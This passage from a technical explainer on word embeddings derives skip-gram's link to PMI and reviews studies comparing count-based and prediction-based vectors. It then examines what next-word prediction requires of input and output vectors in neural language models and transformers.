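$$\frac{d\ell}{dx}=N_{wc}\,\sigma(-x)-k\,\frac{N_wN_c}{N}\,\sigma(x)=0$$

The ratio $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)$ equals $e^x$, which gives

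$$e^x=\frac{N_{wc}\,N}{k\,N_wN_c}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\ln\frac{N_{wc}\,N}{N_wN_c}-\ln k=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\ln k$$

For *coffee* and *cup*, the dot product should be 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. The pair counts give the same result without the formula. Training presents *coffee* with *cup* 30 times, and 20 of those pairs are real, so the best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 2/3, which equals $\sigma(0.69)$. *Coffee* and *the* have 6 real pairs and about 30 random ones, so their dot product should be ln(6/30) = −1.61, which is their PMI of zero minus ln 5.

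The random words are a sample of the neighbours *coffee* would have if words were placed at random. To separate real neighbours from random ones, a model has to learn how much more or less often each word appears near *coffee* than it would by chance, which is what PMI measures. With word2vec's smoothing, the target becomes a PMI that uses smoothed frequencies for the context word.

The shift of ln *k* is the same for every pair of words. In *What the Vec?*, Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) regard it as an artefact of the algorithm and leave it out when they analyse what the vectors mean.

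### Where the equivalence stops

The derivation needs very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg tested it on a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives a table of about 36 billion cells. With 500 entries per vector, the word and context vectors together contain about 190 million numbers. These can't reproduce every cell, so training leaves errors in some of them.

Skip-gram's errors fall mostly on rare pairs. *Coffee* and *Trieste*, which co-occur once, have a target of 3.22 − 1.61 = 1.61, higher than the 0.69 for *coffee* and *cup*. So the ideal table overrates coincidences, as PMI does. But *coffee*–*cup* comes up about 30 times in training, counting both real and random pairs, and *coffee*–*Trieste* only about 1.2 times, so an error on *coffee*–*Trieste* adds much less to the loss. SVD weights both cells equally and would prioritize fitting *coffee*–*Trieste* because its value is larger.

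Pairs that never co-occur have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite dot product can reach. In practice this does little harm when predicting nearby words. Suppose *gravel* and *coffee* never occur together, and the program draws *gravel* twice as a random neighbour of *coffee*. Once their dot product reaches −5, each draw adds only 0.007 to the loss, so lowering the dot product further barely helps. SVD, by contrast, can't work with infinite values.

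The formula also concerns a word and its context, whereas similarity tests compare two words' input vectors. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words a high dot product. Allen and colleagues give a partial argument. Interchangeable words have nearly identical rows of PMI values, and any linear compression of the table would keep those rows close together. Skip-gram's compression is nonlinear because of the function $\sigma$, so the argument holds only approximately for skip-gram.

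Allen and colleagues also explain why a word's input and context vectors differ, even though every word is used as both input and context. If *the* had a single vector for both, its dot product with itself would be a sum of squares and could never be negative. But *the* rarely occurs within two words of another *the*, so its PMI with itself should be negative. More generally, the PMI table has negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products among a single set of real-valued vectors cannot have.

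### How close real vectors come

Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a window of two words on each side. They also applied SVD to a PPMI table that they had shifted by ln *k* before setting the negative values to zero. They then measured how far each set of vectors fell from the best possible value of skip-gram's objective:

| Random words per pair (*k*) | SVD, 100 entries | SVD, 1,000 entries | Skip-gram, 100 entries | Skip-gram, 1,000 entries |
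|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 266% | 265% | 7.8% | 6.0% |

Longer vectors brought skip-gram much closer to the optimum for *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 but hardly helped SVD. A larger shift turns more cells of the PPMI table into zeros. SVD gives every cell equal weight, so Levy and Goldberg suspect that it ends up close to a table of all zeros.

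One might expect SVD to do badly on tests of meaning after this, but it didn't. These are the scores for 1,000-entry vectors, with the best *k* for each method and test, alongside those of the shifted PPMI rows without compression:

| | WordSim-353 | MEN | Mixed analogies | Syntactic analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted PPMI | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| SVD | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |
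| Skip-gram | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |

The methods differ little on the two lists of human ratings, and Levy and Goldberg call them on a par. Skip-gram beat SVD on both sets of analogies. The uncompressed PPMI rows did better still on the mixed set, which includes questions about capital cities, but on purely syntactic questions such as *good* : *best*, skip-gram was 16 points ahead of every other method. Levy and Goldberg guess that the syntactic questions depend on very common neighbours such as *the*, *many* and *will*, and that skip-gram does well because it gives frequent pairs more influence.

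### The case for prediction

Six months before that paper came out, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski published the first systematic comparison of the two approaches, *Don't count, predict!* (2014). They had worked with count vectors for years, found the enthusiasm for word2vec annoying, and wrote that their "secret wish was to discover that it is all hype".

They built 36 sets of count vectors and 48 sets of CBOW vectors from the same 2.8 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. The count vectors used windows of two or five words, two ways of reweighting the counts, and either no compression, SVD or another form of matrix factorisation. The CBOW vectors varied in window, length, training method and subsampling. A selection of the results, with correlations multiplied by 100:

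| Test | Count, best setting for the test | CBOW, best setting for the test | Count, worst overall setting | CBOW, worst overall setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 62 | 75 | 16 | 60 |
| MEN | 72 | 80 | 21 | 68 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 76 | 91 | 49 | 71 |
| Sorting 402 concepts into 21 categories | 66 | 75 | 24 | 65 |
| Typical subjects and objects of verbs | 41 | 41 | −6 | 33 |
| Semantic analogies | 60 | 66 | 1 | 10 |
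| Syntactic analogies | 43 | 71 | 0 | 40 |

With the best settings, CBOW beat counting on 13 of 14 scores and tied on the other. The scores are not fully independent, since two come from subsets of WordSim-353 and the overall analogy score combines two others, but the pattern is clear. A bad choice of settings also hurt CBOW much less. Baroni and colleagues recommended switching to prediction.

Baroni and colleagues also tested published vectors from the older Collobert–Weston model, which was trained to prefer the actual middle word of an 11-word window over a random replacement. Those vectors scored 48 on WordSim-353, 57 on MEN and 56 on TOEFL, all well below the best count vectors. If the study had used them to represent prediction, it would have concluded that counting works better. A predictive objective was therefore not enough to beat counting, and something else about word2vec must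 have mattered.

In reply, Lebret and Collobert (2014), in *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations*, compared words by the Hellinger distance, which is based on the distance between the square roots of their context probabilities. Square roots shrink the gap between common and rare contexts, much as logarithms do. The compressed vectors did well on similarity and analogy tests. The method could also compute a new word's vector directly from its counts, whereas a prediction method would have to train one.

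### Most of the gap was in the settings

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the two sides had not competed on equal terms. Word2vec came with several improvements that its designers had already tuned, and the count methods had none of them. Most of these have a direct equivalent for counting:

- Smoothing means raising the context words' counts to the power 3/4 when computing PMI. This makes rare context words look more common than they are, so their PMI falls.
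- Subsampling and word2vec's preference for nearer neighbours can apply to the text before anyone counts the pairs.
- The number of random words, *k*, becomes a shift of ln *k* in the PPMI table.
- Skip-gram gives its word and context vectors equal treatment. SVD can do the same by using $U_d\sqrt{\Sigma_d}$, or $U_d$ alone, in place of $U_d\Sigma_d$.

Levy and colleagues made 672 sets of vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, using PPMI, SVD, skip-gram and GloVe with different combinations of settings. They tested each set on six lists of human ratings and two sets of analogies.

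With a two-word window and all the extras off, SVD beat skip-gram on five of the six rating lists. On relatedness, for example, SVD scored 0.658 and skip-gram 0.587. If prediction were inherently better at capturing similarity, it should have kept some of its lead here. Levy and colleagues then tuned every method on half of each test and scored it on the other half:

| Two-word window, tuned settings | WordSim similarity | WordSim relatedness | MEN | SimLex-999 | Rare Words | Google analogies | MSR analogies |
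|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.744 | 0.382 | 0.457 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| SVD | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.777 | 0.425 | 0.508 | 59.1% | 46.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.789 | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.433 | 0.449 | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| GloVe | 0.720 | 0.605 | 0.728 | 0.388 | 0.389 | 66.6% | 59.1% |

SVD averages 0.633 over all six rating lists, and skip-gram averages 0.630. PPMI scores within about a point of skip-gram on the Google analogies, which mix semantic and syntactic questions. The MSR analogies, which are all syntactic, are the only test on which PPMI and SVD both score far from skip-gram.

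The analogy scores depend heavily on the formula used to choose the answer. The figures in the table come from a formula that multiplies cosines. With the standard method of adding and subtracting vectors, PPMI's accuracy on the MSR questions falls from 53.5% to 30.6%, while skip-gram's falls only from 64.4% to 61.7%. So the PPMI vectors contain a good deal of grammatical information that the standard method misses.

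Smoothing was the only setting that Levy and colleagues felt they could recommend in all cases. It raised PPMI's best score on the MSR analogies by 9.2 points and on the Rare Words list by 3.5. Subsampling lowered PPMI's MSR score by 12.2 points and skip-gram's by 5.4, which fits the idea that common words like *the* provide much of the grammatical information.

Another setting adds each word's context vector to its word vector, as GloVe does. The dot product of two such sums has four parts:

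$$(\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{c}_1)\cdot(\mathbf{w}_2+\mathbf{c}_2)=\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{w}_2+\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{w}_2$$

The first two parts are high for words with similar neighbours, such as *coffee* and *tea*. The last two are high for words that occur next to each other, such as *coffee* and *cup*. As expected, adding the context vectors raised skip-gram's score on WordSim relatedness by 2.2 points and lowered its score on SimLex-999 by 2.3. So the same trained skip-gram model can yield vectors that better reflect relatedness or similarity, depending on whether people add its context vectors to its word vectors.

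Levy and colleagues attribute the 2014 result to smoothing and the shift, which Baroni and colleagues used only for prediction, and to SVD with the full $\Sigma_d$, but these may not explain all of it. Using the full $\Sigma_d$, with no other extras, lowers SVD's average on the rating lists from 0.612 to 0.551 with a two-word window and from 0.584 to 0.484 with a ten-word window. But the best count vectors in the 2014 study were uncompressed PPMI rows, which don't use SVD. Smoothing adds a little over 3 points per task on average, while CBOW led by 13 points on WordSim-353 and 8 on MEN. Levy and colleagues also used a different corpus and did not repeat the synonym or categorisation tests, so some of CBOW's lead on those tests may have another cause.

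CBOW could in principle encode something that counting does not, namely information about combinations of neighbours. It predicts from all the words in the window at once, so its objective does not reduce to a table of word pairs as skip-gram's does. Levy and colleagues looked for such an advantage using word2vec's recommended settings. SVD with equivalent settings beat CBOW on four of the six rating lists, and CBOW came first only on the MSR analogies.

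### Small corpora and rare words

The large comparisons used billions of words. With less text, counting tends to win. Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, trained the same methods on four sizes of sample from one collection of web pages. Their correlations on MEN were:

| Words of training text | PPMI | SVD | Skip-gram | CBOW |
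|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 million | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 100 million | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

No method works well with only a million words of training text. On the TOEFL questions, where guessing gets 25%, PPMI scored 26% and both prediction methods scored 15%. The amount of text prediction needs to catch up with counting also varies by test. At 10 million words, skip-gram was behind SVD on MEN but ahead of it on TOEFL and SimLex-999. *Comparative study of LSA vs Word2vec embeddings in small corpora* (2016) likewise found skip-gram better than LSA at about 10 million words and worse below that. Its explanation is that prediction methods have many parameters and need a lot of text to fit them. Counting can start with less text because a single co-occurrence already puts a meaningful number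 in the table.

Sahlgren and Lenci's ordinary SVD used the full $\Sigma_d$, so the table probably understates what SVD can do. They also tried a version that discards the 200 strongest patterns and keeps the next 2,800. It had the best overall results on corpora of 10 million and 100 million words, and was competitive with skip-gram at a billion. Discarding the strongest patterns is a drastic way to stop them from dominating the vectors, and its success supports Levy and colleagues' point about weighting.

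Counting and prediction methods overlap in how well they handle rare words. For test items made up of words that occur at most 728 times in the billion-word corpus, Sahlgren and Lenci report average scores of 27 for CBOW, 26 for PPMI, 19 for skip-gram and 18 for SVD. CBOW, a prediction method, scored closer to PPMI, a counting method, than to skip-gram, the other prediction method. The exact order is uncertain because there were only 350 such items, and SVD came first on Levy and colleagues' Rare Words list.

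Smoothing helps here too. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) adds a constant to every count before computing PPMI. The resulting vectors beat skip-gram by the widest margin on the smallest corpora and had the best score on the Rare Words list. They also matched or beat the alternatives in Maltese and Luxembourgish, which have much less text available.

Long PPMI rows failed completely in one experiment. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (2016) generated 100,000 sentences from an artificial grammar and added 20 test words that each occurred once. A classifier had to decide from a word's vector which of two kinds of context the word could appear in. It put all 20 words in the same class when it used PPMI rows, but classified all 20 correctly when it used vectors from prediction methods.

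This happens because the PPMI row of a word seen once is almost all zeros. If its single neighbour is *a*₅, its row has nothing in common with that of a word whose neighbours were *a*₃ and *a*₇, even though all the *a* words behave alike in this grammar. Short vectors can encode the similarity of the *a* words, so one example is enough to place the new word. But SVD makes the same sort of link, as it did with *human* and *user* in the memo titles in the previous section, so the experiment is better evidence that compression helps than that prediction does.

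### What is left of prediction's lead

Skip-gram's advantage on syntactic analogies has held up best. Levy and colleagues offer two explanations: skip-gram gives frequent pairs more weight, and it uses the negative associations that PPMI deletes. Neither requires a model to predict anything, and the evidence favours the first. In Salle and Villavicencio's experiment with LexVec, restoring the negative values raised accuracy on syntactic analogies by only three points. GloVe, a count method that also gives frequent pairs more weight but never trains on pairs that don't occur, scored above both PPMI and SVD on the MSR questions. An earlier paper by Levy and Goldberg found that PPMI matched skip-gram on these questions, though its PPMI table recorded each neighbour's position, which skip-gram did not have.

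Prediction also has practical advantages. When Levy and colleagues moved to a corpus of 10.5 billion words, skip-gram took about half a day per run, while PPMI and SVD needed too much memory to be practical. With a ten-word window, the extra text raised skip-gram's score on the MSR analogy test from 55.7% to 72.9%. On three of the six rating lists, though, tuning the settings on the smaller corpus helped more than adding text. Skip-gram was never far behind the best method on any test, which makes it a safe choice for someone who doesn't want to tune anything.

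Larger comparisons since then have mostly supported the 2015 result. When the count methods get the recommended settings, skip-gram and CBOW still tend to rank near the top, but their lead over SVD and GloVe is often too small to be statistically significant. Their lead is clearest when the vectors are used as input to another system, such as a part-of-speech tagger. *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings* (2026), which develops a new method from PPMI, still attributes many of the differences between counting and prediction to the choice of settings.

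The methods produce largely the same similarities between common words, but can produce very different ones for rare words, even with the same corpus and comparable settings. Almost any reasonable method finds the same nearest neighbours for a word with thousands of examples, but when there are only a hundred, the result depends much more on how the method fills in what the text doesn't show.

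## What does next-word prediction require of its word vectors?

Next-word prediction trains a model to score possible next words accurately. Training shapes the word vectors only through those scores, so what the vectors must encode depends on how much computation lies between them and the scores. In the simplest model there is almost none, so the vectors have to reproduce a table of values for word pairs, as they do in skip-gram.

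### One preceding word and no hidden layer

Suppose a model's only input is the current word $w$, and it scores each candidate next word $c$ by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, the dot product of $w$'s input vector and $c$'s output vector. As in skip-gram, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p(c\mid w)$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this model a zero-layer transformer.

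Let $n_w$ be the number of times $w$ occurs in the text, and $n_{wc}$ the number of times $c$ comes directly after it. The total loss is

$$L=-\sum_{w,c} n_{wc}\ln p(c\mid w)$$

Now raise a single score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$ slightly. Every occurrence of $w$ adds $p(c\mid w)$ to the derivative of the loss, and every occurrence that $c$ follows subtracts one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})}=n_w\,p(c\mid w)-n_{wc}$$

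If the vectors are long enough for each score to take any value independently, the loss is lowest when this is zero for every pair. The predicted probability then equals $n_{wc}/n_w$, the observed probability $P(c\mid w)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\ln P(c\mid w)+a_w$$

The constant $a_w$ is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. It can be any number, because adding the same amount to all of a word's scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. In the 2,500-word text, *cup* directly follows 12 of the 25 occurrences of *coffee*, a probability of 0.48. If *from* follows three of them, the score of *cup* must be higher than that of *from* by ln(12/3) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

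Skip-gram with a full softmax has the same solution, except that it predicts a random neighbour instead of the next word, so it gives *cup* a probability of 0.2 as a neighbour of *coffee*.

### What comes after a word and what comes before it

*Coffee* never directly follows *cup* in this text, because "of" always comes between them when *cup* is first. The next-word model's targets are ln 0.48 = −0.73 for *cup* after *coffee* and minus infinity for *coffee* after *cup*. Counting with a symmetric window gives the pair a count of 20 in both directions. Full-softmax skip-gram has different targets for the two directions, ln 0.2 for *cup* near *coffee* and ln 0.1 for *coffee* near *cup*, but only because *cup* is twice as common as *coffee*.

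In next-word prediction, a word's input vector has to predict what comes after the word, and its output vector has to fit what comes before it. *A* and *an* follow much the same words, so they can have similar output vectors. But almost no word can follow both, so their input vectors must produce very different scores. A row of co-occurrence counts from a symmetric window combines the words that come before with those that come after.

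### Where word frequency goes

The targets of the next-word model and of PMI are closely related:

$$\ln P(c\mid w)=\text{PMI}(w,c)+\ln P(c)$$

The extra term is the log frequency of the predicted word. *The* and *mug* each make up 6 of *coffee*'s 100 neighbours, so full-softmax skip-gram has the same target for both, ln 0.06, although their PMI values are 0 and 2.71. PMI measures how much more often a word appears near *coffee* than its overall frequency would suggest, so predicting the word also requires that overall frequency.

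This affects input and output vectors differently. The term $\ln P(c)$ doesn't depend on $w$, so it adds the same list of numbers to every input word's row of targets. The differences between two rows are the same as with PMI, up to a constant, but the cosine between them can change because both rows now share a large part. Each output vector, however, must reflect its own word's frequency.

A model can keep frequency out of the vectors by adding a learned constant, called a bias, to each word's score. The bias can equal $\ln P(c)$, which leaves the dot product to represent PMI, much as in GloVe. Bengio's model has such biases, but many transformers don't. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without biases can imitate them by keeping one entry of its vectors fixed at 1. The matching entry of each word's output vector then acts as that word's bias, so the output vectors again encode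 frequency.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), the older technique that negative sampling simplifies, also corrects for how often each word comes up in the random draws.

In the *coffee* example, suppose the program draws five random words for each real one. The text has 25 real next words after *coffee*, and 12 of them are *cup*. The program therefore draws 125 random words, and about 2.5 of them are *cup*. The odds that a *cup* is real are 12 to 2.5, and the logarithm of these odds is 1.57. In negative sampling, the dot product itself must equal 1.57. This is the PMI of the ordered pair, ln(0.48/0.02) = 3.18, minus ln 5.

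NCE instead uses the dot product minus $\ln q(c)$ as its estimate of the log odds, where $q(c)$ is the share of random draws that are $c$. For *cup*, $\ln q(c)$ is ln 0.02 = −3.91, so the dot product must be 1.57 − 3.91 = −2.34. That equals ln 0.48 − ln 5. In general,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\ln P(c\mid w)-\ln k$$

According to Levy and Goldberg, NCE factorises this table. Some versions also include $\ln k$ in the correction, which removes the shift.

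Because of the correction, vectors trained with NCE have to encode word frequency, as they do with the full softmax, whereas negative sampling leaves most of it out. If the program draws rare words more often than their frequency warrants, the target of negative sampling changes but NCE's stays the same. Unlike the full softmax, NCE leaves no free constant $a_w$, because each score has to be right on its own and not just relative to the others.

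### From one word to a long context

A model that uses only the preceding word predicts badly, but tables of counts for longer sequences quickly become impossible to fill. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 24 billion trillion five-word sequences, so most of the sequences in a new text won't have appeared in the training text. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) proposed word vectors as the solution. If *tea* and *coffee* have similar vectors, what the model learns from a sentence containing one also applies to similar sentences containing the other.

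The main neural language models differ in how they turn the input vectors $\mathbf{w}_1,\dots,\mathbf{w}_t$ of the preceding words into the vector $\mathbf{h}$ that they compare with the output vectors:

| Model | Computation of $\mathbf{h}$ |
|---|---|
| Bengio's feedforward network (2003) | $\tanh(H\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vectors of the last few words joined end to end |
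| Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton's log-bilinear model (2007) | $\sum_i C_i\mathbf{w}_i$, with a separate matrix $C_i$ for each position |
| Recurrent network | $\mathbf{h}_t=\tanh(A\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+B\mathbf{w}_t)$, repeated for each word |
| Transformer | $\mathbf{w}_t$ plus the outputs of all layers |

In the log-bilinear model, each preceding word adds to a candidate next word's score independently of the other words, because the model has no nonlinear step before the softmax. A recurrent network updates a running summary of the text, which lets it use a context of any length. In a transformer, attention layers copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers then transform the vector at each position separately.

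The earlier derivation still holds for all of these if the whole preceding text $x$ replaces the single word $w$:

$$\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}=\ln P(c\mid x)+a_x$$

This constrains the output vectors and the final vector $\mathbf{h}$. The input vectors no longer appear in it.

### How training moves the two kinds of vector

Let $y$ be the actual next word and $p_c$ the probability that the model gave to word $c$. The gradient for an output vector is

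$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{c}}=(p_c-1)\,\mathbf{h}\ \text{ if } c=y,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{c}}=p_c\,\mathbf{h}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

In the earlier example, where the model gave *coffee* a probability of 0.67, the pull on *coffee* has a weight of 0.33, and the pushes on *tea* and *gravel* have weights of 0.24 and 0.09. The weight of the pull always equals the total weight of the pushes, so under plain gradient descent the average of all the output vectors doesn't change.

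An input vector's gradient has to pass back through the network:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{w}_i}=J_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_c p_c\,\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{y}\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the output vector of the actual next word. The matrix $J_i$ contains the rate at which each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ changes with each entry of $\mathbf{w}_i$. For a word that isn't in the context, $J_i$ is zero, so its input vector doesn't change.

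As a result, a rare word's input and output vectors are trained very differently. *Trieste* occurs once in the 2,500-word text. With a full softmax, every prediction moves its output vector, towards $\mathbf{h}$ when *Trieste* is the next word and away from $\mathbf{h}$ otherwise. Its input vector moves only for predictions whose context includes *Trieste*. The zero-layer model makes only one such prediction, but a transformer makes one for each later word with *Trieste* in its context window.

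The zero-layer model is also the simplest case for seeing what an input vector learns, because $\mathbf{h}$ is the current word's input vector and $J_i$ changes nothing. Over the whole text, the input vector of *coffee* moves towards the output vectors of the words that follow it and away from those of the words the model wrongly predicted. *Cup* makes up 48% of the pull towards followers. Two words with the same followers get the same pulls.

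Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derive these gradients for a general network and argue that the same pattern should partly hold in a transformer. The current word's vector goes directly into $\mathbf{h}$ as well as through the layers, so its gradient contains the zero-layer term plus others. Their approximation keeps the zero-layer term and leaves out attention. It predicts that words with similar next-word distributions will have similar input vectors, and that words with similar previous-word distributions will have similar output vectors.

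They tested this by training 12-layer models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on five kinds of text, including mathematics problems and Wikipedia. Words with very similar vectors tended to have similar distributions, but the match was weaker for less similar pairs. In the mathematics text, for example, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" usually come before an asterisk or a closing bracket, and their input vectors ended up very close together. The token "/e" never occurred in that text, and its input vector was not close to theirs.

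### Why layers loosen the link to counts

Even the zero-layer objective constrains only the dot products between input and output vectors. Doubling the first entry of every input vector and halving the first entry of every output vector would leave all the predictions the same but change the cosines between input vectors. The same is true of skip-gram. So which words are close together depends not on the objective alone but also on the random starting values, the path that training takes and any penalty on long vectors.

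Layers leave the input vectors much less constrained. If the first layer is flexible enough, it can turn *coffee*'s input vector into whatever the later layers require, like looking up a code number in a table, so the input vectors only need to be distinct. Two words with the same followers could in principle have unrelated input vectors and still produce the same $\mathbf{h}$.

Elhage and colleagues describe what remains of the original link in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that starts with the input vector, so part of every score is still the dot product of an input vector and an output vector. This direct path can only capture what the current word alone predicts about the next one. The layers also predict many of the same word pairs, so the direct path represents only what the layers don't. It often seems to cover pairs that no general rule of grammar would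 predict, such as *Barack* and *Obama*.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models of up to a billion parameters for a small set of weights (a subnetwork) that could predict the next word from the current one with all other weights set to zero. They compared each next word's surprisal (its negative log probability) under a model with its surprisal under a simple table of word pairs (bigrams). The full models correlated with the table at 0.58 to 0.74, while the best subnetworks all exceeded 0.95. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.96.

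The first MLP layer had the largest share of these weights. The first layer also sharply rotated the vectors away from a representation of the current word and towards one of the next. So the step from *coffee* to *cup* seems to happen mostly just after the input embeddings, and the embeddings don't have to align with the output vectors of likely next words.

However, Chang and Bergen always kept the trained input and output embeddings, so the small number of weights doesn't show that the embeddings contribute little. They even found good bigram subnetworks in networks with random weights, particularly after inserting fully trained embeddings. This suggests the embeddings hold much of the information and the first layer makes it usable.

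### Early training favours common pairs

Although the layers could in principle allow almost any input vectors, training doesn't choose among the possibilities at random. It starts from small random numbers, so the model at first gives each of the $V$ words in the vocabulary a probability of about $1/V$. If we put that into the derivative from the zero-layer model and divide by the length of the text, the first steps move each score in proportion to

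$$P(w)\,P(c\mid w)-\frac{P(w)}{V}$$

The score for a pair of words initially rises in proportion to the pair's frequency minus what that frequency would be if all words were equally likely to come next. Suppose the vocabulary has 500 words, *cup* follows *coffee* 48% of the time, and *Trieste* appears only once, followed by *harbour*. The difference is 0.0048 for *coffee* and *cup* and 0.0004 for *Trieste* and *harbour*, so the score for *coffee* and *cup* initially rises 12 times as fast, even though *harbour* is certain to follow *Trieste* in this text.

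*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output matrix of a deeper transformer also starts out as this table of word pairs. Attention and the other weights grow more slowly at first and combine the table with statistics about which words appear anywhere earlier in the text. The proof covers transformers without MLP layers or learned input embeddings. Each word enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so the output matrix has a row and a column for every word.

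Im and colleagues tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they trained a three-layer model of this kind with a small learning rate, the cosine between the real and predicted output matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the text. With a learning rate ten times as high, the cosine for every type of weight was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. The columns of the word-pair table also link words that come after the same words, so *happy* is close to *sad*, *excited* and *angry*.

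They then examined Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary transformer with MLP layers and learned embeddings. Early in training, the similarities between tokens within its layers closely matched the theory. The match later weakened, first in the earliest layers. The model therefore seems to start from the word statistics and gradually move away from them as it learns to use longer contexts.

### Possible and impossible next words

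Another theory concerns the opposite extreme, a model trained for so long that its loss can hardly fall any further. *Coffee* never directly follows *cup*, so its ideal score after *cup* is minus infinity. Lowering that score always reduces the loss a little more, so the vectors grow without limit. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) works out what the vectors look like in the long run.

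The theory treats every distinct stretch of preceding text as a separate context with its own vector $\mathbf{h}_j$, and splits the scores into two parts. The first part stays finite and sets the relative probabilities of the words that can follow. For two possible next words $c$ and $c'$,

$$\mathbf{h}_j\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{c}')=\ln\frac{P(c\mid j)}{P(c'\mid j)}$$

The second part pushes words that never follow the context further and further below those that do. It depends only on which words have followed the context at least once, not on how often. Because this part keeps growing, it eventually determines the direction of the vectors.

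Suppose the vocabulary is *coffee*, *tea*, *gravel* and *ladder*. After "she drank", the next word is *coffee* 90% of the time and *tea* 10%. After "he sipped", the figures are the other way round. *Gravel* and *ladder* never follow either context. The scores for "she drank" can be written as $R+1.1$ for *coffee*, $R-1.1$ for *tea* and $-R$ for the other two. For "he sipped", *coffee* and *tea* swap scores. The difference of 2.2 is ln 9 and never changes, while $R$ grows as training goes on. If the model produces these scores with the shortest vectors that can do so, we get:

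| $R$ | Probability left for *gravel* and *ladder* together | Cosine of the two context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.59 |
| 10 | about one in a billion | 0.86 |

The cosine between the two context vectors approaches 1, although the model still predicts *coffee* in one context and *tea* in the other. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. Similarly, the output vectors of two words end up close together if the words are possible in many of the same contexts. That would make *coffee* and *tea* similar even if one is far more common than the other. But the example also shows that this process can be slow, because the impossible words lose almost all their probability long before the two context vectors become similar, and by then training increases $R$ very slowly.

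The theory relies on several strong assumptions:

- The vectors have at least as many entries as there are words in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B has about eight times as many tokens as entries per vector.
- Training can choose each context's vector freely, whereas a real network has to compute all of them with the same weights.
- The loss gets as low as the training text allows, which large language models don't achieve.
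- Ordinary training ends up where a vanishingly small penalty on long vectors would lead. Zhao and colleagues use this as an approximation and don't prove it.

Their tests met the first and third conditions by using very small vocabularies. A four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words learned about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories. The cosines between its vectors closely resembled the predicted ones. "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar context vectors, and verbs such as *go*, *eat* and *sing* had similar output vectors. The predictions also looked right for a 12-layer model trained on 100 stories, though the researchers could compare that model only with a simpler approximation.

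That approximation is a table with a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word occurs next in that context and 0 if it doesn't, minus the column's average. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study this table with singular value decomposition, as LSA does with its table of words and documents. They find that a model learns the strongest patterns first. In a small dataset of sentences about living things, the strongest pattern separated animals from plants and the next picked out mammals. A two-layer transformer learned the broad categories within 20 passes through the data, and finer ones such as "lives in water" between passes 40 and 200. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove this order only for a squared-error loss, not for the cross-entropy that language models use.

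Single patterns from larger datasets usually had no clear meaning. Grouping words by whether they were positive or negative on each of the top five to seven patterns produced more meaningful groups, such as past-tense verbs, names, months and numbers. The same method also found meaningful groups in the output embeddings of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These groups are weaker support for the theory, because many other accounts also predict that similar words will have similar vectors. The case where vectors have fewer entries than there are words in the vocabulary remains open.

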